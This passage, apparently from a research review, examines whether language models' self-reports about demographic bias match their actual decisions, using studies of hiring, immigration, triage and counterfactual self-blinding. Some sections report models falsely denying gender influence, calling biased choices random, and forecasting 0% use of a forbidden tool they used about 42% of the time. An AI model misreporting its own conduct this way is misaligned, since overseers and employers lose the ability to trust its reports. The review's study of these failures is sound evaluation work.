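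Javadov and colleagues found a larger effect of wording. Their original prompt included a reassurance that repeating the current answer was normal if the missing half would add nothing. Removing it for two of the models raised the predicted rate of change on the film task from 10% to 32%. The models still underestimated the changes in most of the reworded tests, and admitting to more change doesn't necessarily make their predictions more accurate.

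### Before or after, in the same conversation or another

A model asked after its decision can read what it decided and invent a justification. Asking beforehand prevents this, but the question may affect the decision. In *The Self-Report Inversion*, the order made almost no difference to how often models named the wrong figure. But having to list influences in either order reduced the average shift towards that figure, from about 10% to 5% when the list came first and to 4% when it came second.

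Asking a model about its bias can change the behaviour being tested. Suppose an employer asks about gender in the same message as Laura's application, and the model then treats Laura and Daniel alike. If the model denies gender bias, it would be right about that conversation but could still be wrong about the thousands of applications it screens without being asked.

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem on a larger scale. Eleven models filled in two questionnaires and did four tasks. They played a card game that measures risk-taking, answered moral dilemmas and were then challenged on their answers, rated their confidence in factual answers, and took a text version of the Implicit Association Test. One questionnaire covered the Big Five, which are broad personality traits such as agreeableness. The other asked about one behaviour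 at a time, for example whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in the card game.

The researchers ran everything twice, with the questionnaire and the task either in one conversation or in two separate ones. For each model and task they then correlated the questionnaire scores with the behaviour, over about 54 runs with different settings. The Big Five predicted almost nothing, with no average correlation above 0.07 in the first three tasks below. The specific questions did better, as these averages show:

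| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated confidence | +0.67 | +0.53 |
| Giving in to disagreement | +0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The values in the first and third rows are in or near the range of roughly 0.25 to 0.50 that earlier research found for the link between people's intentions and their behaviour. The second row calls for caution, because several models almost never gave in to disagreement when their own questionnaire answers were still in the conversation, but gave in 75% to 100% of the time in a new one. Their answers had predicted their behaviour only because the questionnaire had influenced it. Gu and colleagues advise starting a new chat for every prompt because models tend to keep later answers consistent with earlier ones.

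The implicit bias row is the closest to demographic bias, and its correlation is negative in both columns. Kocielnik and colleagues interpret this as models stereotyping more when they state a stronger intention to be unbiased. Their scoring could also explain the result. The questionnaire described either an unbiased way of sorting words or a fast, intuitive one, and the researchers scored behaviour by how well it matched the description. A model that always endorsed the unbiased way and always stereotyped to the same degree would produce a negative correlation, even though its stated intention had no effect on its stereotyping.

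Either way, the stated intention did not show how the model would behave. The pattern was strongest in two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 (correlation −0.97) and 3.7 Sonnet (−0.95), and weak or absent in three other models, including GPT-4o mini. But these results concern word associations, not decisions about applicants.

When researchers ask a model whether bias affected a decision it has already made, they have to ask in the conversation that contains the decision, or at least supply a copy of it. They can still check the answer by running paired prompts in fresh conversations that include no question about bias. When they ask the model to predict its behaviour or describe its biases in general, they can collect the self-report and test the behaviour in entirely separate conversations, which is closer to how an employer would use a model's assurance that it is unbiased.

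### Room to say "it depends"

Most tests require a choice, such as yes or no. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of letting models decline to choose. They had 24 models rank 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, once by stating which of two values should take priority and once by choosing between actions in 3,000 dilemmas that set the values against each other. They then computed the rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

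When models had to choose one value over another, both in stating their priorities and in the dilemmas, the correlation between statements and decisions varied widely by model. Mahajan and colleagues then let the models call two values equal, or answer that it depends, when stating their priorities. Models did so in 48% to 100% of comparisons. When those answers were excluded, the stated priorities matched behaviour better, and for Llama-3.1-405B the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because too few decisions remained to rank the values.

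The improvement suggests that a forced answer sometimes hides the lack of any clear preference. But the higher score covers only the comparisons on which a model gave a definite answer, so a model could avoid ever being wrong by always answering "it depends".

These were abstract values, but the same choice arises with demographic bias. "It depends" may be the most accurate answer to "are you biased against women?", because the direction of a bias often changes with the task and the format. It is an evasion when the model is asked whether changing Laura's gender would change a particular decision. If the model could also defer the hiring decision itself, researchers would lose some of the flips they need to check its report.

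Javadov and colleagues gave models a forced choice between two full statements, because answers to agree-or-disagree questions can change sharply when the questions are paraphrased.

### Why accuracy is a poor score

In a hypothetical test, researchers run 200 pairs of applications, and changing the applicant's gender flips the decision in 20 of them. They then ask the model whether gender mattered in each pair. A model that always says no is right about 180 pairs, or 90%, but finds none of the flips. A second model says that gender mattered in 18 pairs and is correct about 10 of those. It misses 10 flips and raises 8 false alarms, so it is right about 182 pairs, or 91%, which is nearly the same score as the first model's even though it found half the flips.

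Balanced accuracy separates them by giving flips and non-flips equal weight, however rare the flips are:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of flips reported + share of non-flips correctly denied)

For the flat denial, this is ½ × (0% + 100%) = 50%. For the second model, it is ½ × (10/20 + 172/180), or about 73%.

| Answers | Flips found | False alarms | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
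| Always "no difference" | 0 of 20 | 0 of 180 | 90% | 50% |
| Always "it mattered" | 20 of 20 | 180 of 180 | 10% | 50% |
| "It mattered" for 18 pairs | 10 of 20 | 8 of 180 | 91% | 73% |

A model that answers at random also scores 50% on average, whatever share of pairs it flags.

In *The Self-Report Inversion*, models asked with the "actually changed" wording answered correctly in 331 of 360 trials, a plain accuracy of 92%. Denying every influence would have been correct in 336 trials, or 93%. But the models' balanced accuracy was about 69%, compared with 50% for constant denial.

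*Did the Model Use That?* applied this score to eleven frontier models that answered factual questions after a user had suggested an answer. The models scored between 50% and 66%. Nine of them named the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases in which it had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini named it in 71% of those cases, but also in 65% of the cases in which it had made no difference, so its admissions were weak evidence that the suggestion had changed its answer. GPT-5.5 was more selective, with rates of 55% and 23%. These tests did not involve demographic attributes, but a model that always denied gender bias, or always admitted to it, would fail in the same ways.

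Balanced accuracy can make a model look better than it is when flips are very rare. If only 2 of the 200 pairs had flipped, a model with the second model's rates would find 1 flip and give about 9 false warnings. Its balanced accuracy would still be 73%, but about nine in ten of its warnings would be false. Javadov and colleagues therefore also report precision, the share of a model's warnings that are correct, and compare it with the precision of random warnings. In the original example, precision is 10 out of 18, or 56%, against 10% for random warnings.

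Small samples also make the scores imprecise. A model that finds 10 of 20 flips might have a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%, so a test of that size could only distinguish two models whose rates differ greatly.

Answer changes caused by noise also count unfairly against a model that correctly denies being influenced. *Did the Model Use That?* reduced this noise by rerunning each question four times without the suggestion. The suggestion counted as influential if the model gave the suggested answer at most once in those runs, and as not influential if the model gave it three or four times. The researchers left out cases with two. In their broader tests, Karvonen and colleagues similarly dropped prompt changes that shifted the rate of a behaviour by more than 15 but less than 50 percentage points. These exclusions make the labels more reliable, but the scores then apply only to clear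 cases, and many demographic effects are smaller than 15 points.

If a model gives a probability that gender mattered, researchers can score its answers with the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require a cut-off between yes and no. Karvonen and colleagues report it alongside accuracy. The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen flip received a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-flip. Guessing would score 0.5, as it would on balanced accuracy.

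When models report numerical weights, the usual score is the correlation between reported and estimated weights, which can be high even when a model misreports the weight of a demographic attribute. Suppose that experience, education, skills, references and gender have true weights of 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5, and that a model reports 52, 22, 16, 10 and 0. The correlation is 0.99, although the model reported that gender had no influence. To assess reports about gender, researchers have to look at its weight separately, preferably across many tasks or models in which the true weight varies.

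### What a guess or another model would score

A balanced accuracy of 73% means that a model's reports contain information about its flips, but that information needn't come from knowledge of itself. If most of the 20 flips involved applicants who barely met the requirements, anyone could have scored well by flagging the borderline applications. Similarly, if a model's training text included studies of other models that favour women, it might report the same bias on that basis and be correct.

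The first baseline is therefore a guess from common knowledge. Researchers can write down a simple rule, or ask people or models what they expect of language models in general, and score these guesses the same way as the self-reports. Simple rules can be hard to beat. In *Did the Model Use That?*, the rule "name the user's suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it" scored 76% to 89% without access to the model. It works because models rarely arrive at a particular wrong answer unless someone has suggested it. But the rule can't distinguish a model that followed the suggestion from one that would have given the same answer anyway, and the user needs to know which happened.

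The second baseline is a prediction by another model with the same information. Karvonen and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.8 the conversation in which the tested model had answered, and asked whether a given change to the prompt would have changed the answer. They also trained two Qwen models to predict the effects of such changes on their own behaviour. Training improved their predictions considerably, but on unfamiliar cases they predicted their own behaviour only about as well as Opus did, with AUROCs within 0.03 of Opus's.

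Opus is a more capable model, so its general ability might have made up for its lack of inside information in this comparison. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also used a design from Binder and colleagues (2024), in which two models learn to predict one model's behaviour from the same record of it. If that model has privileged access, it should predict itself better than the other model can. They tested Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with each model's behaviour as the target in turn, and found no such advantage.

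In the invented test, another model might read the same 200 applications and decisions and also find 10 flips with 8 false alarms. The first model's 73% would then not be evidence of privileged access. An employer could still use the first model's reports as a warning, but the other model's reports would work equally well.

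## What models say when asked directly, and how it compares with what they do

In early 2023, the Harvard psychologist Mahzarin Banaji, who helped coin the term "implicit bias", suggested that a student ask ChatGPT, "What are your implicit biases?" It answered, "I am a white male." When Banaji asked the same question a month later, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Mahzarin Banaji Is Probing the Black Box of LLMs*, ChatGPT answered that, as a machine, it had no biases except any it might have inherited from its training data. It also cited research on the subject, including Banaji's own.

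Banaji believes that the biases had stayed the same and that ChatGPT had learned to cover them up, much as a child learns to give socially acceptable answers. Two answers can't establish this, because the same version might have produced both by chance, or OpenAI may have changed the model in between. Nobody could check either answer against behaviour, because neither predicts any particular decision. But the first answer shows that a model doesn't always deny bias when asked, and even the second allowed that the model might have inherited some.

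Many studies have since reported that models reject bias in what they say but show it in how they behave. Most of these studies, however, asked models for their opinions about social groups. If a model acts against an opinion or principle it has stated, that does not make the statement a false self-report.

### Rejecting a stereotype and reproducing it

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, tested eight models between December 2023 and May 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Developers have since replaced all eight. GPT-4 did well on existing tests of openly stated bias. It overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people". When a question gave too little information to tell which of two people it described, GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time.

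The researchers then adapted the Implicit Association Test into a task that a model can do in writing. They gave the model two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words about weddings and offices. The model had to write one of the names next to each word. For this pair of names, the score is:

bias = (share of Julia's words that are about weddings) + (share of Ben's words that are about offices) − 1

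The score is 1 if the model follows the stereotype completely, 0 if it shows no association and −1 if it reverses the stereotype. In one answer, GPT-4 put "white" next to all eight pleasant words and "black" next to all eight unpleasant ones, a score of 1. Across the eight models, Bai and colleagues found bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes they tested.

They also tested whether each stereotype affected GPT-4's decisions. For example, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which a workshop on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. In a similar test about hiring, it tended to recommend Black candidates for a secretary's job and White candidates for an executive's. When GPT-4 did the word task and the decision in the same prompt, the odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times higher for each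 additional point on the association score. Part of that link may come from the shared prompt, because the text GPT-4 used to make the decision included its word list.

Only one small check in this work resembles a self-report. Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its own responses for bias, and it largely failed to find any. GPT-4 was judging a piece of text, though, and a single response may contain little bias to find. Assigning Ben the management workshop once is unobjectionable. The bias appears only when he gets it in most of many runs, and GPT-4 had no record of the other runs.

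Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit vs. Implicit*, brought words and behaviour closer together by testing both on the same sentences. They used six models from before 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the first step, a model filled two gaps in a sentence such as "___ relates to career as ___ relates to family", choosing from a mixed list of men's and women's names. In the second, it rated its agreement with the completed stereotype, now about men and women in general, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Six models, six stereotypes, two steps and 200 repetitions of each make 14,400 trials. The table shows the lowest and highest result among the six models:

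| Stereotype | Filled the gaps with the stereotype | Agreed with the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Age and pleasant or unpleasant words | 45% to 86% | 0% to 7% |
| Disability and pleasant or unpleasant words | 49% to 91% | 0% to 17% |
| Gender and career or family | 48% to 94% | 0% to 38% |
| Gender and occupations | 73% to 100% | 0% to 55% |
| Race and pleasant or unpleasant words | 27% to 46% | 0% to 1% |
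| Gender and science or arts | 43% to 79% | 0% to 14% |

The two columns have different baselines. A model that picked two names at random from a list with five from each group would produce the stereotype about 28% of the time, so the lowest results for race are no higher than chance. The scoring also counts "neutral" as rejecting the stereotype. Still, for most of these stereotypes, the gap between the columns is far too large to be an effect of the scoring.

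The agreement column doesn't show uniform rejection either, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with 55% of the statements about gender and occupations. Zhao and colleagues had used official statistics to pair occupations dominated by men with occupations dominated by women, so a model could have agreed because it read the statement as a description of the workforce.

In the second step, which Zhao and colleagues call "self-reflection", the model rates a sentence that doesn't mention the model or its earlier choice. Disagreeing with "men relate to career as women relate to family" expresses an opinion about men and women. A self-report would answer a question such as "How often would you put a man's name next to 'career'?"

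The researchers also examined how model size and alignment training affect the gap between the two scores. In Meta's Llama models before alignment training, larger models agreed with stereotypes less but reproduced them more. The largest agreed with 3% and reproduced 72%. They then gave two small Llama models alignment training and tested them every 100 steps. Agreement fell almost to zero, while the rate of stereotyped choices stayed roughly the same.

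This supports the idea that such training changes models' statements about groups more than their behavior. But alignment training apparently doesn't always lower stated agreement with stereotypes. The largest Llama model agreed with 3% of stereotypes before its alignment training, while the released version, which had been through Meta's full training, agreed with 21% on average across the six rows of the table. A model not yet trained to follow instructions may use a rating scale unreliably, which would make the 3% hard to interpret.

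### Decisions made in character

*Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Li, Shirado and Das, 2025) found the widest gap between what models say and what they do, and tracked it across four generations of OpenAI's models. The study combined four scenarios, such as whether to evacuate before a possible flood or whether to join a protest against official advice, with gender, race and political ideology, giving 12 cases.

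To measure the model's behaviour, the researchers had it write 100 personas for each group, such as women, then play each persona and make a decision, such as whether to evacuate. To measure what it says, they told it that somebody had evacuated, for example, and asked for that person's most likely gender, with "unknown" as an option. Each gap is the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest rates.

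| Model | Direct question: cases with a significant gap | Direct question: average gap | Personas: cases with a significant gap | Personas: average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 12 of 12 | 81 points | 2 of 12 | 7 points |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 9 of 12 | 74 points | 10 of 12 | 55 points |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0 of 12 | 0 points | 9 of 12 | 51 points |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 12 | 8 points | 11 of 12 | 55 points |

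Newer models had mostly stopped guessing people's demographic groups from their actions, but when they played personas from different groups, the personas acted very differently. When GPT-4o played Asian personas, 99 of 100 followed advice to stay away from a protest, while none of the Black or Native American personas did.

This is weaker evidence of false self-reports than the table suggests. The direct question is again about other people, and the behaviour is less like a hiring decision than it looks, because the model is imitating a woman or an Asian person rather than assessing applicants. Li and colleagues could compare six of the differences with research on real people. All six went in the same direction as in that research, although the models often exaggerated them. For instance, women do evacuate more often than men, and a simulated woman is not disadvantaged by evacuating.

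Persona gaps may have risen from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5-turbo partly because the newer model was better at playing a role, which would be less worrying. GPT-3 mostly made the same decision whatever the persona. The gaps also depended on the instructions. Li and colleagues had asked the model to describe, in each persona, how likely the person would be to evacuate. When they gave GPT-4o only a name and a stated group, the gender and race gaps in the flood scenario disappeared. If asked about that version of the task, GPT-4o would have been right to say that race would not change its decision.

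### Interviews about immigration decisions

Mao and Zhao came closer to a self-report by interviewing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about the same kind of immigration decisions they had the models make. GPT-3.5 replied that gender "should not influence" such decisions, but as discussed above, this stated a principle and did not describe its choices. Mao and Zhao also asked both models to explain how they would decide two cases from the experiment. One case compared two men and the other two women, so gender could not have tipped either choice, and the explanations could not show whether the models would admit to its influence.

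On nationality, the models sounded in some respects more biased than their choices were. GPT-4 suggested in its interview that applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia might need "additional scrutiny and security checks", but it did not disfavour those applicants in the 10,000 choices. The estimated weights imply that it would pick an Iraqi over an otherwise identical Indian, the nationality used for comparison, about 59% of the time. Germans had a similar advantage over Indians. The human participants in the original experiment clearly disfavoured Iraqis.

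Calling for extra checks isn't quite the same as predicting rejection, so this is at most a loose mismatch. It is still the opposite of denying a bias, because GPT-4 seems to have repeated a familiar concern about certain countries even though that concern had no visible effect on its decisions. That would be the kind of error Nisbett and Wilson described in people who explain their choices with a plausible theory.

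### Current models forecasting their own bias

Very few researchers have asked current models directly whether a demographic attribute would change their decision and then checked the answer. One of the closest tests is *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?*, though it covers only dilemmas between values. In it, some models falsely labelled gender as having no influence on choices they often changed when the experimenters swapped the genders.

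The other close test, *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, one of which used Tamkin and colleagues' 70 decision questions. The models included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with and without step-by-step reasoning, and six smaller models.

To measure behaviour, the researchers sorted the questions into nine topics and had each model answer every question ten times for each type of applicant. For each topic, they then calculated the gap between each group's rate of "yes" and the rate for a 40-year-old white man. Some gaps were positive and some were negative. They also asked each model to predict its own gaps by comparing the two applicants. They correlated the predicted gaps with the measured ones to test whether a model can predict where its bias is larger or smaller and in which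 direction it runs. A model that predicted the same gap everywhere would score zero.

They compared these self-reports with predictions made in other ways:

| Who or what the prediction was about | Information given | Correlation with the measured gaps |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | A description of the situation | −0.11 |
| AI agents in general | A description of the situation | +0.15 |
| The model itself | Its own measured gaps on other topics | −0.16 |
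| The model itself | The exact questions | +0.26 |
| AI agents in general | The exact questions | +0.26 |
| Other models, each predicting itself | The exact questions | +0.29 |

The first row is closest to an employer asking a model about its bias before using it. The answers did not help identify where the model was biased. Seeing the exact questions made the model's predictions about itself more accurate, but it improved predictions about AI agents in general just as much. The average of other models' predictions about themselves was about as accurate as the model's own prediction. On this evidence, a model's answer about its own bias is mostly a guess about how AI models behave.

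That result would be unsurprising if all models had the same biases, because there would then be nothing specific to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much each model's pattern differs from the others':

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between one model's gaps and the average gaps of the other models, and c is the highest correlation possible given the measurement noise. If the model follows the shared pattern as closely as can be measured, r equals c and the share is zero. For the demographic gaps, the share was about 0.76, one of the highest values among the nine evaluations. Models therefore differed considerably in their biases, and their self-reports missed most of these differences.

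The exact values are not very reliable. The gaps in five of the twelve model settings were too noisy to score, which left seven settings of five models, with 33 gaps each. The correlation also depended on the topics. On the topics the researchers had used to choose the wording of their questions, the smaller models' forecasts from a description correlated with their own behaviour at about +0.35, compared with −0.11 across all scored models on the topics held back for the final test. The negative value is therefore not evidence that models get their biases backwards. On both sets of topics, the forecasts resembled predictions from other sources. The smaller models' forecasts agreed with one another far more closely (+0.74) than with the behaviour of the model that made them.

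One result hints at some further self-knowledge. When models saw the exact questions, their forecasts added a little information about their own demographic gaps beyond what the other models' behaviour could predict (a partial correlation of +0.15). Blandfort and Pawar point out that a model could do this by reading the questions well, without any self-knowledge.

More capable models were not clearly more accurate about their own biases. In the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for the three leading models than for the smaller ones. The uncertainty range runs from 0.12 lower to 0.17 higher, so the true difference could be a modest improvement or a decline.

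These forecasts concern average gaps across a topic, so they don't test whether a model knows it would have answered differently about a particular applicant. *A database to support the evaluation of gender biases in GPT-4o output* (2025) contains prompts for another test that would be worth running on current models. The prompts ask GPT-4o, "What are your own values and biases?" and have it guess how strongly it associates various traits with each gender before it takes an association test. Psychologists have used this procedure to find out how well people know their own implicit attitudes.

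### Where models deny, and where they don't

Blandfort and Pawar found flat denial in other parts of their study. When pressured to use a forbidden tool, every model forecast that it would do so 0% of the time. The models whose behaviour varied enough to score used it in about 42% of cases on average. After the researchers explained the test in more detail to the six smaller models, five still answered exactly 0%. Across six harmful behaviours, models' forecasts about themselves were 15 points lower than their forecasts about AI agents in general.

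Models' predictions of demographic gaps in their own behaviour were on average within 3 points of their predictions for AI agents in general. This similarity doesn't establish that models are candid about discrimination. The flattering answer about a harmful behaviour is obviously "never", but a demographic gap can be positive or negative. A model that shrank all its gaps towards zero would therefore make predictions that were too low for positive gaps and too high for negative ones, and these errors could cancel in the average. The smaller models were not simply answering "no difference" every time, however, because their forecasts correlated with each other at +0.74, and constant answers can't correlate with anything.

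The wording of the questions may explain part of the contrast with the interviews. Asking a model to compare its treatment of two applicants presupposes that the treatment could differ, while asking "does gender influence your decisions?" invites a statement of principle.

Models also claim to be impartial without being asked. In one experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), models had to choose an activity at random but favoured the ones they preferred. The researchers estimated the share of biased choices as 2(p − 0.5), where p is how often the model picked its preferred activity, which gives 60% for a model that picked it 80% of the time. The reasoning that models wrote before answering rarely mentioned this bias. Instead, they described the choice as random or warned that a language model can't be perfectly random and that this was their best attempt.

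A model that calls its lopsided choice "random" is misdescribing its own behaviour, which is closer to a false self-report than rejecting a stereotype is. Models do this even when the choice is between activities, which suggests that false claims of impartiality don't depend on the subject being race or gender. Training models to avoid discriminatory statements could hardly explain these cases.

Models may still under-report sensitive attributes more than other factors. The models in *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* left gender out of almost all their reasons for recommending a physician. They also under-reported a factor that isn't sensitive, the physician's position in the list, but perhaps less completely. Position accounted for 8.2% of the measured importance and appeared in at most 4% of the reasons. The models omitted these factors from their reasons but did not deny using them.

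In Kocielnik and colleagues' word-sorting task, models' stereotyped answers barely changed from one conversation to the next. A stated intention to be unbiased therefore seems to have had little effect on them.

There is little evidence that models generally respond to questions about their demographic bias with confident denial. The best-documented finding is that models from 2023 and 2024 rejected stereotypes and then reproduced them, which is a mismatch between opinion and behaviour. Some current models directly and falsely denied bias on one benchmark. GPT-4's overstated concern about Iraqis and the varied forecasts in Blandfort and Pawar's study are evidence against a general pattern of denial. It is easier to show that models' self-reports are inaccurate than that models deny bias, since the forecasts in that study were poor even when the models acknowledged a difference.

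### When a denial is correct

A model that denies bias may be right. Any of the five recent models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested could have accurately denied a large average bias in the study's tasks. A researcher who counted every denial as a failure of self-knowledge would assume a bias that the models' behaviour in these tasks doesn't show.

Whether a model's denial of bias is correct can depend on which audit the researcher uses to check it. Lukk collected earlier audits and found that they contradict one another, even about the same models. Some report an advantage for women and ethnic minorities, some a disadvantage, and some no difference. The audits used different tasks, and some presented candidates one at a time while others had the model compare them.

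In Bai and colleagues' study, GPT-4 treated demographic groups almost alike on the 70 yes-or-no questions from Tamkin and colleagues, but followed stereotypes when it had to divide two roles between two people. It was less biased when the researchers rewrote these role decisions as yes-or-no questions about one person. If they had asked GPT-4 whether gender affects its decisions, "no" would have been nearly right for the yes-or-no questions but wrong for dividing roles.

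An average near zero can also hide effects on individual decisions, as it did in Shafiei and colleagues' moral dilemmas. In the dilemmas that didn't spell out the consequences, learning that a person was Black changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's decision in that person's favour at a rate of 13.0% and against them at a rate of 11.5%, a net effect of only 1.4 points. This result would support a claim by the model that it treats Black people neither better nor worse on average, but would count against a claim that race makes no difference to its decisions, although some of the changes may be noise.

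Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, never changed its decision for any of the five groups in the same test. If it had denied any influence there, the denial would have been true, but it would not have shown that the model can report its own biases, because a program that always answers "no" would also have been right.

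## Asking a model what it would have decided without knowing race or gender

After a model rejects Laura, the employer could ask the model what it would have decided if it hadn't known that she was a woman. This is a harder question than whether her gender mattered. To answer correctly, the model has to predict its own decision on the blinded version, the same application without the demographic information. The employer can then run the blinded version and compare the model's decision with its prediction.

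In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), Brian Christian and Matan Mazor of the University of Oxford asked two models what they would have decided without knowing a person's race or gender. Few other experiments come as close to testing self-prediction about race and gender. People do badly at similar tasks. After learning how something turned out, they misjudge what they would have expected beforehand, even when researchers warn them about the error. A model might have the same trouble because the word "woman", for example, is still in the text it uses to compute its answer.

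### Building the blinded versions

Christian and Mazor started from the 70 yes-or-no questions that Tamkin and colleagues had published, but found that many prompts meant to differ only in demographics also differed in wording, because a language model had written out each variant. When they grouped prompts that should have differed only in race, 91% of the groups contained some other difference too. In a question about military recruitment, for example, a 60-year-old white woman was "elderly" and a 60-year-old Hispanic woman was "young", so a model that treated them differently might have been responding to the adjective rather than to race.

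They therefore wrote one fixed text for each question, with slots for race, gender and pronouns. They dropped five questions, including two in which "yes" was the bad outcome, such as having an account suspended. They also left out age because many ages made no sense in context. For example, one prompt described a 20-year-old retired schoolteacher. Combining the remaining 65 questions with two genders and four races gave 520 prompts. Another 65 prompts were blinded versions, which mentioned neither race nor gender and called the person "they".

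The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download, and OpenAI's much more capable GPT-4.1. They recorded the logit difference L for each prompt. GPT-4.1 gave noticeably different probabilities when they repeated a prompt, even at temperature zero, so they averaged 50 calls.

### How far race and gender moved the decisions

Stating a person's race and gender moved L up or down by an average of 1.34 for Qwen and 3.85 for GPT-4.1. If a model had a 50% chance of answering "yes" on the blinded version, a shift of 1.34 would change that chance to 79% or 21%, and a shift of 3.85 would change it to 98% or 2%.

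Both models consistently favoured Black people, and Qwen also favoured women, but these preferences explain only some of the average movements of 1.34 and 3.85. Qwen also became more likely on average to say "yes" when the prompt stated any race and gender. Removing the information changes the text in other ways too, for example by turning "she has" into "they have". Yang and colleagues found that a harmless paraphrase can change models' answers about as much as a change of gender, and Christian and Mazor report no such comparison. The two averages may therefore overstate how much race and gender themselves mattered.

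The scale also exaggerates some of the differences. If GPT-4.1 has a 99% probability of answering "yes" to the blinded version, a shift of 3.85 either raises that to 99.98% or lowers it to 68%, so "yes" is still the more likely answer. The averages don't separate such cases from ones in which the decision flipped, so we can't use them to work out how many people would have been treated differently.

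### Three instructions

Christian and Mazor then gave the models the full version again, with race and gender stated. With each prompt, they either told the model not to discriminate, told it to ignore all race and gender information, or asked what it would have decided if it hadn't known the person's race or gender. The model always had to answer "yes" or "no" without reasoning first.

The researchers compared each answer with the model's answer to the blinded version. If a model could follow the third instruction, the distance between the two answers would have been near zero.

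| Added instruction | Qwen: average distance from the blinded answer | GPT-4.1: average distance from the blinded answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| What if you hadn't known? | 5.46 | 9.24 |

All three instructions moved the answers further from the blinded ones. The question that asked most directly for the blinded decision moved them furthest.

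Denying that race and gender affected a decision amounts to predicting that the blinded decision would be the same. That prediction would have been off by 1.34 for Qwen and 3.85 for GPT-4.1. The models' own estimates were off by 5.46 and 9.24, so repeating their original decisions would have been more accurate.

Taken literally, both models' estimates implied that race and gender had influenced them more than they really had. A model that thought race and gender hadn't mattered would have given an estimate close to its original answer. But Qwen's estimates differed from the blinded answers by 5.46 on average, while its original answers differed from them by 1.34, so its estimates and original answers must have differed by at least 5.46 − 1.34 = 4.12 on average. For GPT-4.1, the minimum is 5.39.

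This is weak evidence of candour. The third instruction can also be read as a request to decide again, this time fairly, and Tamkin and colleagues had used similar wording for that purpose. Neither model stated that race or gender had affected its decisions. Christian and Mazor inferred a prediction from the probability of one word, and a model that treated the question as a new decision would have produced the same kind of data. The result is therefore good evidence that the models did not reproduce their blinded decisions when asked to, but weaker evidence about what they would say if an employer asked whether race had played a part.

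### Fairer between groups, further from the blinded decision

By another measure, the same instructions reduced the models' preferences for particular groups overall, but both models still favoured Black people under all three. Qwen also still favoured women, and slightly more so when told to ignore gender or to estimate what it would have decided without knowing it.

A model can treat groups more equally and still get further from its blinded decision. Suppose a model decides on a scholarship and L is −1.0 for the blinded application, which means a 27% chance of "yes".

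| | L for a woman | L for a man | Gap between them | Average distance from −1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | −0.6 | −1.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| "What if you hadn't known?" | +3.1 | +2.9 | 0.2 | 4.0 |

With no instruction, the model slightly favours the woman but would probably reject both applicants, as it would the anonymous one. When asked for its blinded decision, it treats the woman and the man almost identically and would accept both. The gap between them is a quarter of what it was, but the model's answers are now ten times as far from its actual decision on the anonymous applicant.

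In the actual scholarship question, the gender bias reversed instead. GPT-4.1 originally favoured men by 0.67 on average, and did so within each of the four racial groups, but it favoured women by 1.95 when it had to estimate its decision without knowing race and gender. Qwen originally favoured women by 0.22, then favoured men by 1.19 after being told not to discriminate. Reversals like these can cancel out over many questions and make the average look fairer, even though the individual decisions are no less sensitive to gender than before.

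Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, found a similar split by counting changed decisions, a method that doesn't depend on logits. They took 9,346 cases from a Boston emergency department's records, added invented names, and had models assign each patient one of five urgency levels. Then they swapped the patient's gender and name. Google's Gemini-3-Flash assigned a different level in 11.7% of the pairs. It rated the woman as less urgent than the man 1.34 times as often as the reverse.

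When Young and Matthews told the model to rely only on clinical severity and not let demographics influence it, that ratio fell to 1.10. The instruction made the changes more balanced but no less frequent, as the model still changed its level in 11.7% of the pairs.

Chance explains little of this for Gemini. After the researchers removed name, age and gender, the two versions of a case should have been identical, and Gemini gave them different levels only 0.5% of the time. The other four models' results are harder to interpret. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave different levels to 11.9% of these blinded pairs, about as often as when gender differed, so its flips could be mostly noise.

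### Why the estimates moved away from the blinded answers

Christian and Mazor conclude that the models, like people, can't "un-know" what they know. Forecasting research supports the general point. A fair test of forecasting needs questions whose outcomes the model doesn't know, so researchers test whether a model can behave as if its training had ended earlier.

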